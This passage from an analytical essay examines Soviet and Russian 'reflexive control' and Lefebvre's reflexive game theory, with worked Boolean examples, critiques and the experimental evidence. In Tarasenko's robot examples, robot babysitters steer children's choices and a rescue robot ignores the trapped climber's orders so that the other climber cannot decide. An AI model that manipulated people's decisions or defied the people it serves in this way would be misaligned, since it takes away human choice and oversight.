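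Almost anything an opponent does can raise the same suspicion. According to Thomas, some Russians went on to ask whether the concept of information warfare was itself an American trick to make them waste money. In 2005 V. Kovalev, a Russian military academic, saw joint American and Russian modelling of nuclear deterrence as creating opportunities for reflexive control over Russia.

Thomas's story about the Russian constitutional crisis of October 1993 is a stronger case, because it includes a plan and a quick response. Opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. The police let demonstrators overrun a communications post, while the authorities broadcast a staged conversation between two officers about storming the building. One kept telling the other to "get the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and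 his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out and told the crowd to capture the television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. However, Thomas heard this from a lieutenant in the Interior Ministry, and the story makes the ministry's forces look good. The two leaders may also have already been considering capturing the television station.

### Criticism and present standing

Chotikul anticipated the objection that reflexive control can never be a science because nobody can reduce thought to exact quantities. She conceded that this might be true, but argued that thinking in these terms still forces planners to study the enemy, work through moves and countermoves, and approach strategic problems methodically. This is a good defence of a planning habit, but a staff college could teach that habit without Lefebvre's polynomials.

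The habit can also distort judgement, as Chotikul's study shows. She thought that appearing unthreatening was probably the main element of reflexive control, so she warned that Mikhail Gorbachev's friendly manner was no reason to relax. By that reasoning, friendly behaviour is as suspicious as hostile behaviour, and nothing Gorbachev did could have counted against the theory. She even described Soviet research on psychic influence at a distance as a "refinement" of reflexive control.

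Lefebvre set himself a stricter standard, at least in his later work. In the 2013 interview with Петровский, he said that one of his early models of the mind described inner experience but had no predictive power, so he tried to connect it to behaviour. Reflexive control needs the same kind of test, in which the controller records the decision he wants the opponent to make before the opponent makes it.

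Other critics object mainly to how Western writers have used the idea. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* credits reflexive control with keeping the United States and its allies largely passive while Russia worked to dismantle Ukraine. Western governments could have had their own reasons for caution, such as fear of a wider war, so their passivity is weak evidence of control. Thomas's 2019 report lists some twenty uses of reflexive control, including malicious e-mails that supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received in 2012. The e-mails promised instructions for a rally, but opening the attachment installed software that destroyed files. This fits Lefebvre's definition, since the senders chose the decision they wanted recipients to make and gave them a reason to make it. But every other successful phishing e-mail fits it too,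 whether or not the sender knows of Lefebvre.

Saíz Lasheras argues that Western analysts have conflated reflexive control with two unrelated ideas, "hybrid war" (the mixing of military and non-military means) and the "Gerasimov doctrine" (a supposed Russian blueprint). The writer who coined the latter phrase later apologised for it. Saíz Lasheras finds no mention of reflexive control in the Russian debate on hybrid war, and he cites several researchers who deny that Russia used it in Crimea. He has political views about the conflict and calls the 2014 change of power in Kyiv a coup, but he directs his criticism at the Western literature. He recommends studying Lefebvre's theory within its own scientific tradition.

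Russian interest in reflexive control is real, not something Western writers invented. Thomas found that the Russian journal *Military Thought* published a set of definitions in 2018. One of them describes transmitting to an enemy the "justification" for a decision, which is close to Lefebvre's wording from the 1960s. This shows that Russian officers still knew the concept, but not that they had used it successfully.

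Some Western officers and scholars still find the concept of reflexive control useful. De Kievit (2023), in *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine War*, calls using training exercises to disguise combat preparations a classic technique of reflexive control, and gives Russia's Zapad-2021 exercise as an example. Such an exercise would count as reflexive control if its planners meant to lead the other side to a particular decision, such as not mobilising. If they only wanted to hide their preparations, it would be ordinary concealment.

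De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, describes reflexive control as changing how others perceive their "utility sets", roughly what they stand to gain or lose. She suggests, more modestly, that parts of the theory could help analysts structure their assessments of strategic behaviour. Her article is an exploratory literature review and does not test whether the theory would improve those assessments.

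## Control as an equation: the later theory of reflexive games

Lefebvre's early notation left the step from beliefs to a decision informal, and his later theory replaces it with a calculation. In *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory*, a paper for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Lefebvre (1998) wrote that the theory was meant to predict people's "real choices", whereas classical game theory looks for the best ones. His lectures on the theory came out in Russian in 2009 and in English in 2010. The account below follows the step-by-step tutorial in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (Tarasenko, 2010).

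Reflexive game theory predicts a group member's choice from who is allied with whom and what each member urges the others to do. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara own a restaurant and are considering opening on Sundays (α) and raising prices (β). Each can choose to support {α}, {β}, both (written 1) or neither (written 0).

Lefebvre calculates with these choices in Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", which he had already used in his model of ethical systems. It has three basic operations:

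- xy contains the actions that are in both x and y, so {α}{β} = 0.
- x + y contains the actions that are in x, in y or in both, so {α} + {β} = 1.
- not-x contains the actions that are missing from x, so not-{α} = {β}.

The theory represents alliance as logical "and" and conflict as logical "or". Tarasenko (2011), in *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games*, explains that allies can find a compromise, so only the influences they have in common count, while people in conflict never reach one, so the influences of both remain. If two people urge different actions, they therefore have no joint influence as allies, but as opponents they have a joint influence towards both actions.

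Anna (a) and Boris (b) are allies, and Clara (c) is in conflict with both. The polynomial for the group is therefore ab + c.

### The exponent

Lefebvre also wanted the calculation to include each member's image of himself or herself. He used an exponent for this:

P^W = P + not-W

In the expression P^W, P is the polynomial for the group and W is the image of the self. An action is missing from P^W only if it is in W but not in P, so P^W is equivalent to the logical statement "if W, then P".

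To find W, split the polynomial into its parts and write the parts as an exponent of the whole. The parts of ab + c are ab and c, and the parts of ab are a and b. Working from the inside:

1. (ab)^(ab) = ab + not-(ab) = 1
2. W = 1 + c = 1
3. (ab + c)^1 = ab + c + not-1 = ab + c

The exponent has no effect on this group, because not-1 is 0. It changes the result for a group of three allies, where (abc)^(abc) = 1, so all three members choose both actions whatever anyone urges. Tarasenko calls such groups super-active and proves Lefebvre's lemma that any group whose members are all allies or all in conflict is super-active. If Anna, Boris and Clara were all friends and all urged only Sunday opening, they would also raise prices, according to the theory.

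### Solving the decision equation

Each member's decision equation sets that member's letter equal to the result, so Anna's is a = ab + c. Any such equation can take the form

x = Ax + B(not-x)

Replacing the member's own letter with 1 gives A, and replacing it with 0 gives B. For Anna, A is b + c and B is c.

The equation can be solved one action at a time. An action in x appears on the right side only if it is in A, and an action outside x is absent from the right side only if it is also outside B. So x must contain everything in B and nothing outside A, or B ⊆ x ⊆ A, where ⊆ means "lies inside". If B contains an action that A lacks, there is no solution. In Lefebvre's theory, this means that the member cannot make a decision, a state Tarasenko calls frustration.

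Tarasenko (2012), in *Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory*, gives the same ranges for this group as the method above:

| Member | B | A | Range of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | c | b + c | c ⊆ a ⊆ b + c |
| Boris | c | a + c | c ⊆ b ⊆ a + c |
| Clara | ab | 1 | ab ⊆ c ⊆ 1 |

In Anna's row, b and c stand for what Boris and Clara urge on her, and the other rows work the same way. Nobody in this group can end up frustrated, because c is always contained in b + c and ab is always contained in 1.

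If somebody wants Anna to support only Sunday opening, both ends of her range must be {α}. This requires Clara to urge {α} and Boris to urge either {α} or nothing. Tarasenko's tutorial gives the same two solutions, but one of its lists mistakenly swaps Boris and Clara in the second. If Boris urged {α} and Clara urged nothing, as printed there, Anna could support either Sunday opening or neither change. Of the 16 possible pairs of influences, six allow Anna to choose {α}, but only two leave her no alternative.

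Clara has more power over Anna than Boris does, even though Boris is Anna's ally and Clara is not. Anna must support whatever Clara urges, while Boris can only add options.

Nobody can confine Clara herself to {α}. If Anna and Boris both urge {α}, she must include it, but she can still support higher prices too. The only choice they can force on her is 1, by both urging everything. This limit would hold even for a controller who knew every influence exactly, but the controller could get around it by changing the relations. If Boris fell out with Anna and made peace with Clara, the polynomial would be bc + a. Clara's choice would then lie between a and a + b, so suitable influences could fix it at {α}.

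### The inverse task and the robots

Tarasenko distinguishes the forward task, predicting a choice from known influences, from the inverse task, finding all the influences that produce a desired choice. To solve the inverse task, he sets A and B equal to the two ends of the desired range. He calls the solutions reflexive control strategies.

He applies the method to mixed groups of people and robots. In one example, two children are deciding whether to climb a tree (α) or play with a ball (β), and each has a robot babysitter. Each child regards his own robot as an ally and the other pair as competitors. The polynomial is ab + cd, where a and c are the children and b and d are their robots. The first child's choice satisfies

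cd ⊆ a ⊆ b + cd

If both robots urge {β}, neither end of this range can contain α, so the child plays with the ball or does nothing, whatever the other child urges.

The second example is less convincing. One mountain climber has fallen into a rift, and the other can attempt a dangerous rescue (α) or leave it to a robot (β). All three are allies, so the group is super-active and nobody can control it. The robot puts itself in conflict with the trapped climber, for instance by ignoring his orders. This changes the polynomial to a(b + c), where a is the free climber, b the trapped one and c the robot. The free climber's equation now has a solution only if b + c = 1. In Tarasenko's example, the robot prevents this, so the free climber cannot decide and the robot carries out the rescue.

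However, the robot controls only its own influence. If the trapped climber urges both actions, b + c is 1 whatever the robot does, and the free climber chooses both. Tarasenko also gives the robot a filter, based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that overrides the equation for its own choice of β when necessary. Even a successful plan would be closer to the "destructive" variety of reflexive control, since it aims to stop the climber from deciding.

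### Testing the assumptions

The theory requires every pair of people to be either allied or in conflict, with no indifference and no degrees of alliance or conflict. Some patterns of relations among four or more people do not correspond to a polynomial, and the analyst then has to drop people until the remaining pattern does.

Tarasenko's 2012 paper adds earlier rounds of decisions to make the relations and influences less rigid. In its main example, a company director is in conflict with three advisors, who are allies of one another. The director later proposes excluding the third advisor from the final decision. Under the equation, each advisor must support what the director urges, so all three vote in favour, including the third. Tarasenko presents this result as an application of the theory, but it is a good reason to doubt the equation.

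The analyst also has to know all the influences. Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, solves this problem for robots by having them send one another pulses that signal their relations and influences. People, however, may hide theirs. Boris might secretly side with Clara while Anna still thinks he is her ally. Lefebvre's early notation had separate terms for the true situation and for Anna's mistaken view of it, but the later theory uses one polynomial for everyone and derives even the images of the self from it. The equation includes what a liar urges but not the false picture he creates, which was central to most of the earlier examples of reflexive control.

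The ban on selfishness is harder to find in the mathematics. According to Lefebvre's *Lectures on the Reflexive Games Theory* (2010), members pursuing their own interests may not harm those of the group, and this principle is as basic to the theory as the guaranteed result is to classical game theory. But the decision equation has no term for harm, so Anna's choices stay the same even if higher prices would bankrupt the restaurant. The ban also fits war badly, since the defender at the two passes has good reason to harm the attacker. Tarasenko's 2015 paper contrasts the ban with the "pure egoism" of game theory, but a player's payoffs in game theory can include other people's welfare.

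### The evidence

Tarasenko's 2011 paper states that reflexive game theory "has been proven to predict human choices" in groups but gives no data to support this. No published experiment appears to have tested the group equation.

Lefebvre did report tests of a related model, in which one person chooses between a positive and a negative option. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber, in *Functions of Fast Reflexion in Bipolar Choice*, give its equation as

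X = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃

X is the probability of choosing the positive option, x₁ is the pressure towards it at that moment, x₂ is the pressure that the person expects from experience, and x₃ is the person's intention. If x₁ is one half and x₂ and x₃ both equal X, the equation becomes X² + X = 1, so X is about 0.618, the golden section. If x₁ is still one half and x₂ still equals X, then X is two thirds when the person intends to judge everything positively (x₃ = 1) and one half when the person intends to judge everything negatively (x₃ = 0).

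The predictions match the reported results closely. In nine experiments by other psychologists, people saw a pattern too briefly to remember it consciously and later chose between it and a new one. They chose the old pattern, which Lefebvre took to be the positive option, with frequencies between 0.60 and 0.66, averaging 0.62. In separate experiments that controlled people's intentions, the frequencies of positive judgements were 0.67 and 0.5.

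The first set of results is weak evidence, because any mild preference for the familiar could produce a figure near 0.6. Psychologists had also found the 0.62 frequency in judgements of acquaintances in the early 1970s, before Lefebvre explained it. The second set is better evidence because it matches two different predictions. The single-person model is built from the function 1 − y + xy, which equals the exponent x^y when x and y are each 0 or 1. The model's success might therefore lend some support to the exponent, but it is not evidence for or against treating alliance as "and" or conflict as "or".

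Lefebvre and Adams-Webber also describe Soviet experiments from the 1960s that came closer to testing control. A computer program let people learn a profitable way of playing against it, then suddenly changed its tactics so that the same play lost. The players changed their behaviour abruptly, often after realising that the program had misled them. The first phase resembles the creation of a doctrine, but the reported finding is about how people escape from it and doesn't measure how often the program led them to a choice fixed in advance.

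Testing the group equation would be fairly easy. Experimenters could form groups of three friends, have all of them urge only one of two compatible actions, and see whether they choose both, as the theory predicts. The experimenters would first have to define "both". In Tarasenko's babysitter example, the value for both, 1, means that a child is hesitating, but in his company example, choosing two strategies can mean using both in different parts of the firm.

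### Beliefs about beliefs

Novikov and Chkhartishvili, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, use "reflexive game" in a quite different sense. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) defines it as a game in which players choose on the basis of a hierarchy of beliefs. If θ is an uncertain fact, θ₁ is what player 1 believes about it and θ₁₂ is what player 1 thinks player 2 believes. Lefebvre's early notation is similar but puts the letters in the opposite order.

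The other players, as a player imagines them, are called "phantom agents", with their own beliefs and choices. In an informational equilibrium, every real or phantom player makes the best choice given his own beliefs, and players with identical beliefs choose alike. When all the facts are common knowledge, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own choice.

The collapsed bridge shows what this adds to Lefebvre's polynomial. Suppose Y can set an ambush at the bridge or at a ford upstream. Y gains 5 if X comes to an ambush at the bridge, 4 if X comes to one at the ford, and nothing if X goes to the other crossing. X believes that the bridge is standing and that no enemy is near, so he heads for it because that route is shorter. Y knows what X believes, so the phantom X in Y's mind also goes to the bridge, and Y waits there and gains 5. If Y wrongly thought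 that X knew about the collapse, the phantom X would go to the ford, and Y would wait there and gain nothing. To control X in this framework, Y looks for beliefs that make the choice Y wants the best one for X. This is closer to the original idea of reflexive control than Lefebvre's later equation is.

The economist John Harsanyi dealt with beliefs about beliefs in 1967–68. He gave each player a "type", which sums up what the player knows and believes, including beliefs about the other players' types. In the usual version, all players agree on the probabilities of the types. Players in the basic Moscow model instead hold definite beliefs and can be certain of something false. Later mathematicians constructed a general hierarchy that covers all such cases, but Novikov and colleagues consider it too cumbersome for specific problems. Their own model is more convenient but less general. Its basic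 version cannot represent partial certainty, such as Y being 70 per cent sure that X has heard about the bridge.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, compares the wider work of his Moscow school with mechanism design, the Western theory of setting rules so that people with their own goals produce a wanted result. He finds that his school usually describes uncertainty as a set of possibilities and judges a plan by the worst of them, whereas Western models often use probabilities and averages. His school's approach is close to the guaranteed result that Lefebvre's critics defended in 1963. Novikov also lists participants' beliefs among the topics that only his school covers. This claim is too strong, because economists who work on information design also study how to influence choices by deciding what people learn.

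Level-k models, which appeared in the mid-1990s, describe how deeply people reason about one another's choices. A player of rank 0 usually chooses at random, a player of rank 1 chooses the best reply to rank 0, and so on. In the first example of the two passes, an attacker of rank 1 expects the reserve to be at either pass with equal probability, so he goes north, where he gains an average of 5.5, compared with 5 in the south. A defender of rank 2 therefore puts the reserve in the north, and an attacker of rank 3 goes south and gains 6. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower ranks instead of only the rank just below their own.

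Researchers fit these models to people's choices in experiments, so there is more reason to trust their predictions of real choices than those of Lefebvre's group equation. Novikov and colleagues report that the cognitive hierarchy model describes behaviour better when it allows for mistakes and makes them less likely the more a player would lose by them. They also cite work that greatly improved predictions by replacing the random choices of rank 0 with simple rules, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. These rules affect every rank, because each higher rank's choice ultimately depends on what rank 0 is expected to do.
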